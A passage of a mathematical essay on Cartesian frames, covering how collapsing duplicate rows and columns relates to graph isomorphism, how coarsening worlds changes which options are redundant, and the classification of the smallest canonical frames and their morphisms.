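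A common method for such cases is to mark one row and see what follows. If we mark row 1 and then repeatedly mark every row that has a 1 in the same column as a marked row, we mark all six rows of the hexagon's table but only three rows of the other table. This takes little work here, but harder cases may require marking many rows in turn and trying many possible partners for each. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, report that Neuen and Schweitzer proved exponential lower bounds for a broad class of such methods.

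### From tables back to graphs

Testing equivalence is also no harder than graph isomorphism, up to a polynomial factor. In *Normal forms of convex lattice polytopes*, Grinis and Kasprzyk (2013) turn a table into a graph with a vertex for each row and each column, using one colour for rows and another for columns. Every row vertex is joined to every column vertex by an edge labelled with the entry in the corresponding cell. Two tables are the same up to reordering exactly when some isomorphism between their graphs preserves colours and labels.

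Ordinary graphs have no colours or labels, but we can encode them with leaves, which are extra vertices with a single edge. We put a new vertex in the middle of each labelled edge to represent the cell. Then we attach one leaf to each row vertex, two to each column vertex, and i + 3 to each cell vertex whose cell contains the world wᵢ. Any isomorphism preserves the number of leaves at a vertex, so it takes rows to rows, columns to columns, and cells to cells that contain the same world. If we number only the worlds that occur in the tables, the graph's size is at most polynomial in the size of the table.

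We can therefore decide whether two finite frames are equivalent by collapsing both, turning the results into graphs and testing whether the graphs are isomorphic. Together with the argument from graphs to tables, this shows that a polynomial-time method for either frame equivalence or graph isomorphism would give a polynomial-time method for the other.

### How hard graph isomorphism is

*Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) explains that graph isomorphism is one of a handful of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm but are not known to be NP-complete. For decades, the best bound for graphs with n vertices was roughly 2 to the power √n, which Babai and Luks reached in 1983. *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (Babai, 2015) reduced the exponent to a power of log n.

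A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so a polynomial-time algorithm would need an exponent proportional to log n. Babai later corrected a step of the algorithm, and Helfgott's account of the corrected version gives the bound exp(O((log n)³)). In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz proved the bound exp(O((log n)²)), or n^O(log n). Like Babai's, their algorithm breaks the problem into smaller ones. The bound improves largely because the smaller problems inherit the partitions found in earlier steps, so the algorithm doesn't lose progress when it turns to an auxiliary problem.

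This result falls short of a polynomial-time algorithm because a factor of log n remains in the exponent. *Can We Break Fine-Grained and NP-Hardness Barriers if We've Seen the Graph* (2026) says that a polynomial-time algorithm would be a breakthrough.

If no vertex has more than d edges, the new bound is n^O(log d). This is polynomial for any fixed d, a case Luks had already shown to be solvable in polynomial time. The tables of such graphs have at most d 1s in each row, so testing these frames for equivalence is fast even in the worst case.

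In practice, the problem is rarely an obstacle. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) notes that software such as Brendan McKay's Nauty has long made it easy, and that in 1980 Babai, Erdős and Selkow found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for almost all random graphs.

Equivalence therefore appears to be easier to test than whether a single morphism exists, which is NP-complete. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete too, the new algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time, which few computer scientists expect to be possible. Requiring both maps to be bijections between collapsed tables helps, because a row can then only go to a row with the same worlds, each the same number of times. A general morphism's backward map can skip columns or use one column repeatedly, so much less of a row has to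 match.

### Choosing one table from each class

The collapse is unique only up to labels and order. To get the same table from every member of a class, we also need a rule for ordering the rows and columns. For tables of numbers, Grinis and Kasprzyk choose the order that gives the largest table, comparing tables row by row. Trying every order would take too long, so their algorithm first sorts each row in decreasing order and puts the largest sorted row at the top. It can then exchange two columns only if they have the same entry in the top row, and it repeats the procedure on the remaining rows.

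If we rank the worlds by their subscripts, both T₁ and T₂ lead to this table:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| | w₃ | w₂ |
| | w₁ | w₀ |

A similar rule in Kreuzer and Skarke's program PALP helped them classify the 473,800,776 four-dimensional reflexive polytopes, which are higher-dimensional relatives of polyhedra. For graphs in general, computing a standard form is a separate task from testing isomorphism. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz solve only the isomorphism problem, but Babai has also found a quasipolynomial algorithm for computing a standard form.

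## A walker with private thoughts: how the description of worlds decides what is redundant

So far we have taken the worlds as fixed and looked for repeated rows and columns. Another of Garrabrant's examples keeps the situation fixed and changes how much detail the worlds contain. An agent thinks about either green or red and, as a separate choice, either goes for a walk or stays home. Outside it is safe, or there are bears. If the worlds include the thought, we get the frame Z₁:

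| Z₁ | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | w₀ | w₁ |
| **green, walk** | w₂ | w₃ |
| **red, home** | w₄ | w₅ |
| **red, walk** | w₆ | w₇ |

The worlds w₀ and w₄ differ only in the colour the agent is thinking about. All eight cells hold different worlds, so there are no duplicates to merge. If the worlds leave out the thought, we get Z₂:

| Z₂ | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | w₈ | w₉ |
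| **green, walk** | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |
| **red, home** | w₈ | w₉ |
| **red, walk** | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |

The red rows now repeat the green ones, and the table collapses to two rows, "home" and "walk".

Z₁ and Z₂ describe the same walker, but they are not equivalent, because equivalent frames have the same image and these two have no world in common. There isn't even a morphism between them, because the morphism condition requires a cell of one frame to hold the same world as a cell of the other.

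If we wrote w₀ to w₃ in Z₂ instead of w₈ to w₁₁, there would be a morphism from Z₂ to Z₁ that sends both "home" rows to "green, home" and both "walk" rows to "green, walk". But the agent of Z₂ would then have committed to green thoughts, because w₀ contains a green thought, whereas w₈ leaves the colour open.

In a footnote, Garrabrant adds a third table for someone who cares about bears only when the agent goes for a walk and might meet them:

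| Z₃ | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | w₁₂ | w₁₂ |
| **green, walk** | w₁₃ | w₁₄ |
| **red, home** | w₁₅ | w₁₅ |
| **red, walk** | w₁₆ | w₁₇ |

This description has six worlds instead of eight, but nothing collapses. The two columns agree in the "home" rows and differ in the "walk" rows.

### Coarsening

Let W be a detailed set of worlds and V a less detailed one, and let p be a function from W onto V, so that every world in V comes from at least one world in W. Coarsening a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W means applying p to every cell. The result is the frame p°(C) = (A, E, ⋆) over V, with

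a⋆e = p(a·e).

Z₂ is obtained from Z₁ by a map p that sends w₀ and w₄ to w₈, w₁ and w₅ to w₉, w₂ and w₆ to w₁₀, and w₃ and w₇ to w₁₁. To get Z₃ instead, we merge w₀ with w₁ and w₄ with w₅, and rename the other worlds. Neither Z₂ nor Z₃ is a coarsening of the other, because Z₂ leaves out what the agent is thinking, while Z₃ leaves out whether there are bears when the agent stays home.

Two rows become duplicates exactly when p merges their worlds in every column. The size of the collapse therefore depends on which worlds we merge as well as on how many remain:

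| What the worlds include | Number of worlds | Rows × columns after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| thought, walk or home, bears | 8 | 4 × 2 |
| thought, walk or home, bears only on a walk | 6 | 4 × 2 |
| walk or home, bears | 4 | 2 × 2 |
| thought, walk or home | 4 | 4 × 1 |
| walk or home | 2 | 2 × 1 |
| bears | 2 | 1 × 2 |
| whether the agent meets a bear | 2 | 2 × 2 |

The last three descriptions have two worlds each. The agent settles everything in the first of these and nothing in the second. The third has the same pattern as the handshake frame K, because a meeting requires both a walk and a bear.

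### Coarsening preserves equivalence and can create it

If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, the same pair of maps is a morphism from p°(C) to p°(D). We only have to apply p to both sides of the morphism condition:

p(a·h(f)) = p(g(a)⋆f).

p° also preserves identities and composites, which makes this map between categories a functor.

It follows that if C ≃ D, then p°(C) ≃ p°(D). Let (g, h) from C to D and (j, k) from D to C make the frames homotopy equivalent. Going from C to D and back is homotopic to the identity, so the mixed pair (j∘g, id_E) is a morphism from C to itself. It is then also a morphism from p°(C) to itself, so the round trip from p°(C) is still homotopic to the identity. The same argument applies to the round trip from D.

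In particular, C ≃ Ĉ gives p°(C) ≃ p°(Ĉ), so we can collapse a table before coarsening it, though we may have to collapse it again afterwards.

*Functors and Coarse Worlds* points out that the converse fails. If the walker commits to green thoughts, only the first two rows of Z₁ remain. This shorter frame is not equivalent to Z₁, because it lacks w₄ to w₇. If we drop the thought from the worlds, both frames collapse to the same two-by-two table.

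Coarsening makes some inequivalent frames equivalent whenever p merges two different worlds w and w′. The one-cell frame containing w and the one-cell frame containing w′ have different images before coarsening and are identical after it. If p merges no worlds, it only renames them and creates no new equivalences.

So if two options have different rows, they will still differ under any refinement of the worlds, but duplicate options may turn out to differ when we describe the worlds in more detail.

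### Four environments become two

In the walker example, coarsening made rows redundant. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with redundant columns. An agent who wants a snack can ask for chocolate or not. There may be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. The worlds specify what the agent gets:

| | oranges | apples | oranges, chocolate | apples, chocolate |
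|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two rows or columns agree. Now suppose that we record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with a 2 for either fruit and a 3 for chocolate:

| | oranges | apples | oranges, chocolate | apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

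The first two columns agree, and so do the last two. The collapse has only two environments:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the environments we have dropped as irrelevant to the decision. The small table is enough to show that asking is never worse and sometimes better. But which environments can be dropped depends on the agent's tastes. If apples were worth only 1, the four columns would be (2, 2), (1, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 1), and none would merge.

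### Going back to the detailed worlds

We can't undo a coarsening with a single function, because w₈ could stand for either w₀ or w₄. Garrabrant lets the environment choose. For each function q that assigns to every coarse world one of the detailed worlds it covers, the new table has a copy of each old column, with q applied to every cell.

The walker has two detailed worlds for each of four coarse ones, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. The collapsed version of Z₂, a table with two rows and two columns, becomes one with two rows and 32 columns, eight of them distinct. Applying p to this larger table gives 16 copies of each original column, so we recover Z₂ up to equivalence.

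However, we do not recover Z₁. In the new table, the agent only chooses whether to walk, and the environment decides what the agent thinks about. In Z₁, the agent could ensure a green thought. So once we drop the thoughts from the worlds, we cannot tell from the collapsed table whether the agent or the environment controlled them.

### Armstrong's translation

Z₁ and Z₂ are frames over different sets of worlds, so they belong to different categories. In 2021 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, placed both in one larger category, where coarsening is an arrow. He wanted to know how concepts and preferences carry over when people change their model of the world, as physicists did in moving from Aristotle's physics to quantum mechanics.

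Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, defines a generalised model as a set of features with their possible values, a set of environments and a probability distribution Q. An "environment" here is a full assignment of values to the features, not a column of a table. An arrow between two models is a relation r between their environments such that, for any set X of environments in the first model and any set Y in the second,

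Q₀(X) ≤ Q₁(r(X)) and Q₁(Y) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(Y)).

So no set of environments may be more probable than the set of environments related to it. A coarse-graining is a many-to-one relation of this kind, and a refinement is its inverse.

To translate a frame, we use the option, the column and the world as features, so each environment is a triple (a, e, w). The distribution gives a positive probability to a triple only if w = a·e. For Z₁ there are 4 · 2 · 8 = 64 triples. Eight of them have positive probability, and Armstrong suggests giving each of these probability 1/8. Coarsening sends (a, e, w) to (a, e, p(w)) and adds up the probabilities of the triples it merges. The model for Z₂ has 32 triples, eight of which again have probability 1/8.

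"Green, home" and "red, home" are still separate options in this second model. Merging them, and merging the two "walk" options, is another many-to-one relation that satisfies Armstrong's conditions, and it leaves four triples with probability 1/4 each. In this category, dropping the thought from the worlds and merging the repeated rows are therefore the same kind of step. For frames they are different, because collapsing, unlike coarsening, leaves the worlds unchanged.

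The translation also requires probabilities for the walker's options, which frames leave out. With these numbers each of the four options has probability 1/4, although a frame treats the choice as free. When Armstrong maps the models back to frames, all that matters is whether a probability is zero or positive, so many models correspond to the same frame. The correspondence does not favour Z₁ over Z₂.

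### Being less realist about options

Garrabrant values equivalence because it lets us be less realist about options and environments. A realist about options holds that there is a fact about which options an agent has, apart from the worlds they lead to. They would say that the walker in Z₂ has four options and that the collapse wrongly reduces them to two.

Garrabrant would reply that anyone who cares about the thoughts can put them in the worlds, as in Z₁. A world can contain facts about what happens inside the agent as well as facts about bears. Once it does, the rows will differ, and we don't need a separate account of what makes two options distinct.

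This view still depends on facts about when two worlds are the same, which *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes as basic. The view replaces the question of how to count options with the question of how to count worlds. This is worthwhile if the second question is easier, or if we have to answer it anyway.

Some decision theorists work in the opposite direction. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) starts from the observation that "choices do not come equipped with states". Its acts are instructions in a fixed language, such as buying IBM shares if a broker recommends them and Google shares otherwise. It constructs the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences among these acts. In *Language-based Decisions* (2021), formulas of the language describe the states, and the set of outcomes is the same as the set of states. On this approach, we start with the options and have to explain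 the worlds. This is attractive if we think people know their options better than they know everything that could happen.

### Equal outcomes and differences that matter

A natural objection to merging duplicates is that two options with equal outcomes can still differ in ways that matter. Garrabrant has an example where they do. An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It can compute the answer, which makes it hot, or reply without thinking and stay cool. It can also waste energy and then give a fixed reply. Each world specifies whether the number was prime, in addition to what the cells show:

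| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| **say "prime"** | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| **say "not prime"** | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | wrong, hot | right, hot |

If we leave out the heat, the last two rows repeat the two above them, so four rows remain. These have the same pattern as the table for the agent who sees the weather before choosing whether to take an umbrella, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime.

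When the description includes heat, the AI cannot observe whether the number is prime. By definition, observing this would require a row that agrees with "say 'prime'" when the number is prime and with "say 'not prime'" when it isn't. In that row the AI would always be right and stay cool, and no such row exists. Garrabrant concludes that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description. If a set can be defined at both levels, it is ensurable at one exactly when it is ensurable at the other, but an agent may be able to observe it only in the coarse description.

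As with the walker, the reply to the objection is that if the heat matters, it belongs in the worlds. Decision theorists call this move reindividuation, and they have found a problem with it. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Maurice's reason is that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If we split "home" into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version, his preferences no longer violate transitivity.

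We can remove any circle of preferences by splitting the options. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". If we always allow such splits, the requirement of transitivity rules out no preferences.

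Frames have a similar problem. We can replace the world in each cell with a triple of the option, the environment and the old world. Every cell is then different, so no row or column is redundant, and equivalence is the same as isomorphism. At the other extreme, if there is only one world, every table with at least one row and one column collapses to a single cell. The claim that two options are the same therefore has little content until we limit what the worlds may include. This problem is less serious for equivalence than for transitivity, because equivalence is not a standard that an agent could fail to meet.

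Maurice's case also raises a difficulty that the walker's does not, because a world in which he stays home after refusing the mountains contains a fact about another row. If he gives up the option of mountaineering, Garrabrant's committing operation deletes that row and leaves the other cells unchanged, so the "home" row would still contain a refusal that never took place. Putting differences in the worlds works best when they depend only on the option and the environment, as thoughts and heat do.

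### How much detail is enough

We can't settle the matter by always using the most detailed worlds, because there may be no such worlds. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) argues that many outcomes in economic life are so complex that any finite description of them leaves out relevant details. The paper models cautious people, who judge a description by the worst outcome that fits it. A cautious walker who hates thinking about red would value "home, safe" as if it were w₄.

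Broome limits how finely we describe outcomes by treating them as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović objects that this gives no answer in hard cases. Suppose Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to visit them. To decide whether the silliness makes the outcome different, we need to know whether it changes the outcome's value. But to know that, we must already know whether Maurice may reasonably treat the outcomes as different. Filipović therefore suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that requirements like transitivity apply only in some domains. Broome's limit would also be awkward for frames, because it relies on judgements of value, which frames leave out.

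A more modest standard is that a description should contain everything the agent cares about. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory already assumes this whenever it is used to give advice. Someone choosing between bets on the colour of a ball is supposed to care only about the money. If the colour gives her pleasure, a description that lists only the money omits something relevant, and the advice may be wrong. On Mamou's view, decision theory can test consistency within a description but not whether the description is complete, so we need a separate theory of representation.

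Richard Jeffrey's decision theory seems to avoid the question, because its evaluations don't depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. The desirability of staying home is the average of its desirability with and without cowardice, weighted by their probabilities. If staying home is worth 2 with cowardice and 10 without, and cowardice has probability 1/4, then staying home is worth 2 · 1/4 + 10 · 3/4 = 8 whether or not we mention cowardice. Mamou replies that Maurice can still say that plain "staying home" was never the choice he faced. Jeffrey's method doesn't apply to frames as they stand, because it needs probabilities and frames don't include them.

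Garrabrant and colleagues connect the choice of detail with a problem that Leonard Savage raised about "small worlds", the simplified decision problems that people can handle. We want the best act in the small problem to also be the best in a more detailed one. Coarsening lets us state how the two tables are related, but it doesn't guarantee this. In the snack example, asking for chocolate is best in the small table, but it might not be if the detailed worlds included an allergy.

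*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) treats whether to refine a model as a decision in its own right. The host of a party has to choose between outdoors, with an expected utility of 0.62, and indoors, with 0.61. Because these are close, it may be worth dividing "rain" into "downpour" and "drizzle" and assessing each separately. The value of the refinement is the expected gain from being able to choose after the new assessment, so it is zero if no possible assessment would change the choice. By this measure, the walker deciding whether to go out gains nothing from including the colour in the worlds, unless thinking about red or green would make a walk more or less appealing.

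## Frames with one option or none: the smallest canonical frames

The walker's table collapses to a single row of two cells when the worlds include only whether there are bears, and to a single column when they include only whether the agent goes out. Tables this small are few enough to classify completely. Each class of equivalent frames contains one biextensional frame, up to labels and order, which we can call the canonical frame of the class.

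### Tables without cells

Suppose the umbrella agent assumes, impossibly, that it will be neither rainy nor sunny. This deletes both columns and leaves two empty rows, u and n. If the agent instead commits to neither carrying an umbrella nor leaving it at home, the table has two columns and no rows. Both tables are frames, since A and E may be empty.

In the table without rows, the two columns are duplicates. Two columns differ only if some row holds different worlds in them, and this table has no rows. In terms of the definition, a·e₀ = a·e₁ has to hold for every a in A, which is true because A is empty. The same argument shows that all the columns of any table without rows are duplicates of one another. The collapse keeps one column for each class of duplicates, so it merges these columns into exactly one. By transposition, the rows of a table without columns also merge into one.

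This leaves three canonical frames without cells:

| Frame | Rows | Columns | Sets the agent can ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| ⊤ | 1 | 0 | all |

A table has no cells exactly when it has no rows or no columns. A biextensional table without rows has at most one column, so it is null or 0. A biextensional table without columns has at most one row, so it is null or ⊤. All three frames are biextensional because each has at most one row and at most one column, which rules out duplicates. Their images are all empty, but they differ in size, so no two are equivalent.

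*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* proves that there is exactly one morphism from 0 to any frame and exactly one from any frame to ⊤. A morphism from 0 to D has a forward map from the empty set, and only one such map exists. Its backward map must send every column of D to the only column of 0. There are no equations to check, because 0 has no rows. Transposing gives the result for ⊤.

Under the strength reading, 0 has the weakest agent and ⊤ the strongest. The agent of ⊤ can ensure every set of worlds, even the empty one. This is because ⊤ has no environments, so the agent's row has no cells that could lie outside the set.

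Garrabrant proves that ⊤ is also the only frame, up to equivalence, whose agent both controls and observes the same set S of worlds. This follows from the definitions. An agent that controls S has a row a₀ entirely outside S and a row a₁ entirely inside S. If it also observes S, it has a row a that agrees with a₀ in every column where a's world is in S and with a₁ in every other column. But a₀'s world is never in S and a₁'s always is, so a can't agree with either as required in any column. The frame therefore has no columns, and since it has at least one row, it collapses to ⊤. So an agent that can choose its action based on whether it is raining can't also control whether it rains, except in this degenerate case.

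Only frames without rows have a morphism to the frame null, because a function into the empty set must have an empty domain. By transposition, null has morphisms only to frames without columns. A frame with at least one cell therefore has no morphism to or from null.

Garrabrant had to make an exception for null in a theorem about sums. In the sum of two frames, the agent chooses which one to play. The sum has all the rows of both frames, and each of its columns pairs a column from one with a column from the other. Its agent can normally ensure exactly the sets it could ensure in at least one of the two frames. But suppose one frame is a single cell containing w and the other is null. Null has no columns, so there are no pairs, and the sum has one row and no columns. Its agent can therefore ensure every set, although it could ensure only sets containing w in the one-cell frame and no sets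 in null. Garrabrant advises readers to think of null as not a real frame and not to worry about it.

### One row or one column

In a frame with a single row a, two columns e₀ and e₁ are duplicates exactly when a·e₀ = a·e₁, because there is no other row to check. So the collapse has exactly one column for each world in the frame's image S. For example, the row (w₀, w₁, w₀, w₂) collapses to (w₀, w₁, w₂).

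We write 1_S for this frame. It has one option, its set of environments is S, and the environment s yields the world s. Its agent is a powerless bystander who is promised that the world will be in S. Its transpose ⊥_S has one environment and S as its set of options, so the agent picks a world from S. By transposition, every frame with a single column and image S is equivalent to ⊥_S. We abbreviate 1_W to 1 and ⊥_W to ⊥.

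If S is empty, 1_S is ⊤ and ⊥_S is 0. If S contains one world, 1_S and ⊥_S are the same one-cell frame up to labels, since choosing from one world is the same as having no choice. For any larger S, the two frames have different shapes.

If W has k worlds, it has 2ᵏ subsets, so there are 2ᵏ canonical frames with exactly one row and 2ᵏ with exactly one column. The k one-cell frames are in both groups, and null, which has no rows or columns, is in neither. The total number of canonical frames with at most one row or at most one column is therefore 2 · 2ᵏ − k + 1, which is 29 for the four worlds of the umbrella example and 7 for two worlds.

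### Ten frames over two worlds

Let W = {w₀, w₁}. To extend the list to frames with at most two rows and two columns, we only have to add the two-by-two tables without duplicates. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill in such a table, which we can sort by how many cells contain w₁:

- With none or four, all the cells are the same, so there are duplicates.
- With one, neither the rows nor the columns are duplicates. Reordering takes the w₁ to any corner, so this gives one frame, the handshake frame K.
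- With three, the same argument gives one frame, K′, which is K with the two worlds exchanged.
- With two in the same row or the same column, there are duplicates. With two on a diagonal, there are none, and exchanging the rows turns one diagonal into the other, so this gives the coin game M.

These three frames and the earlier seven make ten canonical frames. In the table below, a slash separates rows, L is the one-cell frame from the handshake example, and L′ is the same frame with w₁ as its entry. The environment can ensure a set if every entry in some column belongs to that set.

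| Frame | Entries | Agent can ensure | Environment can ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | no rows or columns | nothing | nothing |
| 0 | one empty column | nothing | every set |
| ⊤ | one empty row | every set | nothing |
| L | w₀ | {w₀}, W | {w₀}, W |
| L′ | w₁ | {w₁}, W | {w₁}, W |
| 1 | w₀ w₁ | W | {w₀}, {w₁}, W |
| ⊥ | w₀ / w₁ | {w₀}, {w₁}, W | W |
| K | w₀ w₀ / w₀ w₁ | {w₀}, W | {w₀}, W |
| K′ | w₁ w₁ / w₁ w₀ | {w₁}, W | {w₁}, W |
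| M | w₁ w₀ / w₀ w₁ | W | W |

The last two columns distinguish every pair of frames except L and K, and L′ and K′. These are also the only pairs with morphisms in both directions.

Leaving null aside, the weakest frame is 0, followed by 1, and the strongest is ⊤, preceded by ⊥. In between are M, the pair L and K, and the pair L′ and K′, with no morphisms from any of these three groups to another. A morphism from L or K requires the target to have a row containing only w₀, and M, L′ and K′ have none. All five frames are their own transposes up to labels, so there are no morphisms in the other direction either. The same argument with the two worlds exchanged rules out morphisms between M and L′ or K′.

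### How many rows n columns allow

A row of a table with n columns is a list of n worlds. If W is finite, there are |W|ⁿ such lists, so a canonical frame with n columns has at most |W|ⁿ rows. By transposition, one with m rows has at most |W|ᵐ columns. For n = 0 the bound is one row, as in ⊤, and for n = 1 it is |W| rows, as in ⊥. If an agent has infinitely many options but faces three environments and two possible worlds, at most 2³ = 8 options remain after the collapse.

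If there are at least two worlds, we can reach the bound by using every list as a row. The ultimatum game does this if we distinguish its worlds only by whether the responder accepts. Its four rows then cover every combination of accepting and refusing across its two columns.

The category theory wiki nLab gives the bound for two worlds in nLab's *Stone gamut*, along with a measure that Vaughan Pratt based on it. Suppose the collapsed table has r rows and c columns. Then P = 2ʳ − c possible columns are missing from it, and Q = 2ᶜ − r possible rows. Pratt's "discreteness" is

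(P − Q) / (P + Q).

It is 1 if every possible row is present, as in the frame ⊥, and −1 if every possible column is present, as in the frame 1. It is 0 for any table with as many rows as columns.

nLab mentions Pratt's remark that, oddly, the measure takes no value from −1/3 to 1/3 except 0. The reason is that each additional row doubles the number of possible columns. If r > c, then

P − 2Q = (2ʳ − 2ᶜ⁺¹) + (2r − c) > 0,

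because the first bracket is at least 0 and the second is positive. So P is more than twice Q, which makes the discreteness greater than 1/3. Transposing gives the case c > r.

The bound limits a frame by its own columns, but a small frame can have morphisms from canonical frames of any size. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Rob Bensinger tried to list every frame with a morphism to the table with rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₂, w₃). Garrabrant replied that there are infinitely many canonical ones, and gave this example:

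| | | |
|---|---|---|
| w₀ | w₁ | w₂ |
| w₀ | w₁ | w₃ |
| w₂ | w₃ | w₀ |

The forward map sends the first two rows to (w₀, w₁) and the third to (w₂, w₃), and the backward map uses only the first two columns. The third column keeps the first two rows from being duplicates. With four worlds, one extra column can separate at most four copies of a row, and k extra columns at most 4ᵏ.

Bensinger's list also mistakenly included the transpose of the original table. The agent of the transpose can ensure {w₀, w₂} but the agent of the original can't, so there is no morphism from the transpose to the original.

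### Options and environments as morphisms

The frames 1 and ⊥ are useful for examining larger frames. Let b be the only option of 1 and j the only environment of ⊥, and let C = (A, E, ·) be any frame.

As in the driver's example, a morphism from a bystander's frame to C selects a row a of C and sends each environment e to the world a·e. Since 1 has a column for every world, every row of C can be selected, so there is exactly one morphism φₐ from 1 to C for each option a of C.

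Garrabrant and colleagues similarly observe that there is exactly one morphism ψₑ from C to ⊥ for each environment e of C. Any morphism from C to ⊥ sends j back to some environment e, and its forward map must then send each option a to the world a·e.

Following φₐ with ψₑ gives a morphism from 1 to ⊥ that sends b to a and then to a·e. The options of ⊥ are the worlds, so there is one morphism from 1 to ⊥ for each world, and this composite is the one for a·e. We can therefore reconstruct the table of C from its morphisms, with a row for each morphism from 1, a column for each morphism to ⊥, and their composites in the cells. K has two morphisms from 1 and two to ⊥. Three of the four composites are the morphism for w₀, and the fourth is the morphism for w₁.

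This also gives another way to understand the morphism condition. Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D = (B, F, ⋆), and consider the composite of φₐ, (g, h) and the morphism from D to ⊥ for an environment f, applied in that order. Composing the first two gives the morphism for the option g(a), so the whole composite gives the world g(a)⋆f. Composing the last two first gives the morphism for the environment h(f), so the composite gives a·h(f). Composition is associative, so g(a)⋆f = a·h(f).

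Two options a₀ and a₁ are duplicates exactly when their corresponding morphisms from 1 are homotopic. These morphisms are homotopic when the forward map for a₀ and the backward map for a₁ together form a morphism. This happens exactly when a₁·e = a₀·e for every e, which is the definition of duplicates. By transposition, two environments are duplicates exactly when their corresponding morphisms to ⊥ are homotopic.

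The collapse of C has one row for each homotopy class of morphisms from 1 to C and one column for each homotopy class of morphisms from C to ⊥. Composing a representative of the row's class with a representative of the column's class gives the world in their cell. The choice of representatives doesn't matter, because composition respects homotopy, and homotopic morphisms from 1 to ⊥ are equal, since neither frame has duplicate rows or columns.

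We can tell whether the morphisms are homotopic without examining the functions that define them. Two options are duplicates exactly when their morphisms have the same composite with every morphism from C to ⊥, so the collapse depends only on how morphisms compose.

### Testing what an agent can do

The morphisms from 1_S to C correspond to the rows of C that lie inside S, so at least one exists exactly when C's agent can ensure S. For the driver with the country road, there are three morphisms from 1, two from 1_S if S = {5, 6}, one if S = {6}, and none if S = {1, 7}. By transposition, the morphisms from C to ⊥_S correspond to the columns of C that lie inside S.

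Garrabrant tests for control with the frame 2_S, which is the sum of the bystander's frames for S and for its complement. It has two rows, and one column for each pair of a world in S and a world outside S. With three worlds in S and two outside, it has 3 · 2 = 6 columns. A morphism from 2_S to C selects one row of C whose worlds all lie in S and one whose worlds all lie outside S, and sends each environment of C to the pair of worlds that the two rows contain for that environment. So such a morphism exists exactly when C's agent controls S. If there are only two worlds and S contains one of them, there is only one pair, and 2_S is ⊥. Of the ten small frames, only ⊥ and ⊤ have a morphism from ⊥, so only their agents control which of the two worlds occurs.

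Garrabrant and colleagues use ⊥ to define what it means for one agent to be part of another. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is the composite of a morphism from C to D and a morphism from D to ⊥. Equivalently, every environment of C is h(f) for some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some environment f of D. If C is a sales department and D is the corporation, fixing what the other departments do gives such a morphism. Each choice by the sales department then determines what the corporation does, and f is the situation the corporation faces.

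Two agents can be subagents of each other without having equivalent frames. For example, the agents in Alice's two dessert frames, with and without the option of asking Bob, are subagents of each other because the backward maps of the morphisms between the frames reach every column of both.

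## One option and two identical environments: whether the collapse has a canonical map

The smallest frame with one option and a duplicate environment has two columns, both containing w₀. Call it R:

| R | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | w₀ | w₀ |

R collapses to the one-cell frame L. A morphism from R to L must send a to L's only row, but its backward map can send L's only column to either e₁ or e₂, so there are two morphisms. The table gives no basis for choosing between them, since exchanging e₁ and e₂ is an isomorphism from R to itself, and applying it before either morphism gives the other. Only one morphism goes from L to R, because both columns of R must go to L's only column.

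To prove that every frame is equivalent to its collapse, we had to pick a member of each class of duplicates. We would not need these choices if some rule gave us a standard morphism from every frame to its collapse.

In the comments on *Biextensional Equivalence*, a reader asked whether the collapse has a universal property, meaning a description in terms of morphisms that determines it up to isomorphism. The reader saw no obvious morphism from C to Ĉ or back, because one of the two maps in the morphism always seemed to go the wrong way. The respondent said that the collapse is a reflector. The reader objected that a morphism from C to Ĉ has to choose an environment from each class, apparently with no natural way to do so, and suggested that only merging rows is reflective, while merging columns is "coreflective". The respondent agreed that this might be right, but still thought the collapse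 met the definition, which on their reading requires a morphism to exist but not to be unique.

The reader was right, as counting the morphisms from R proves. But the respondent was also right in a sense, if we treat homotopic morphisms as equal.

### Rounding up and rounding down

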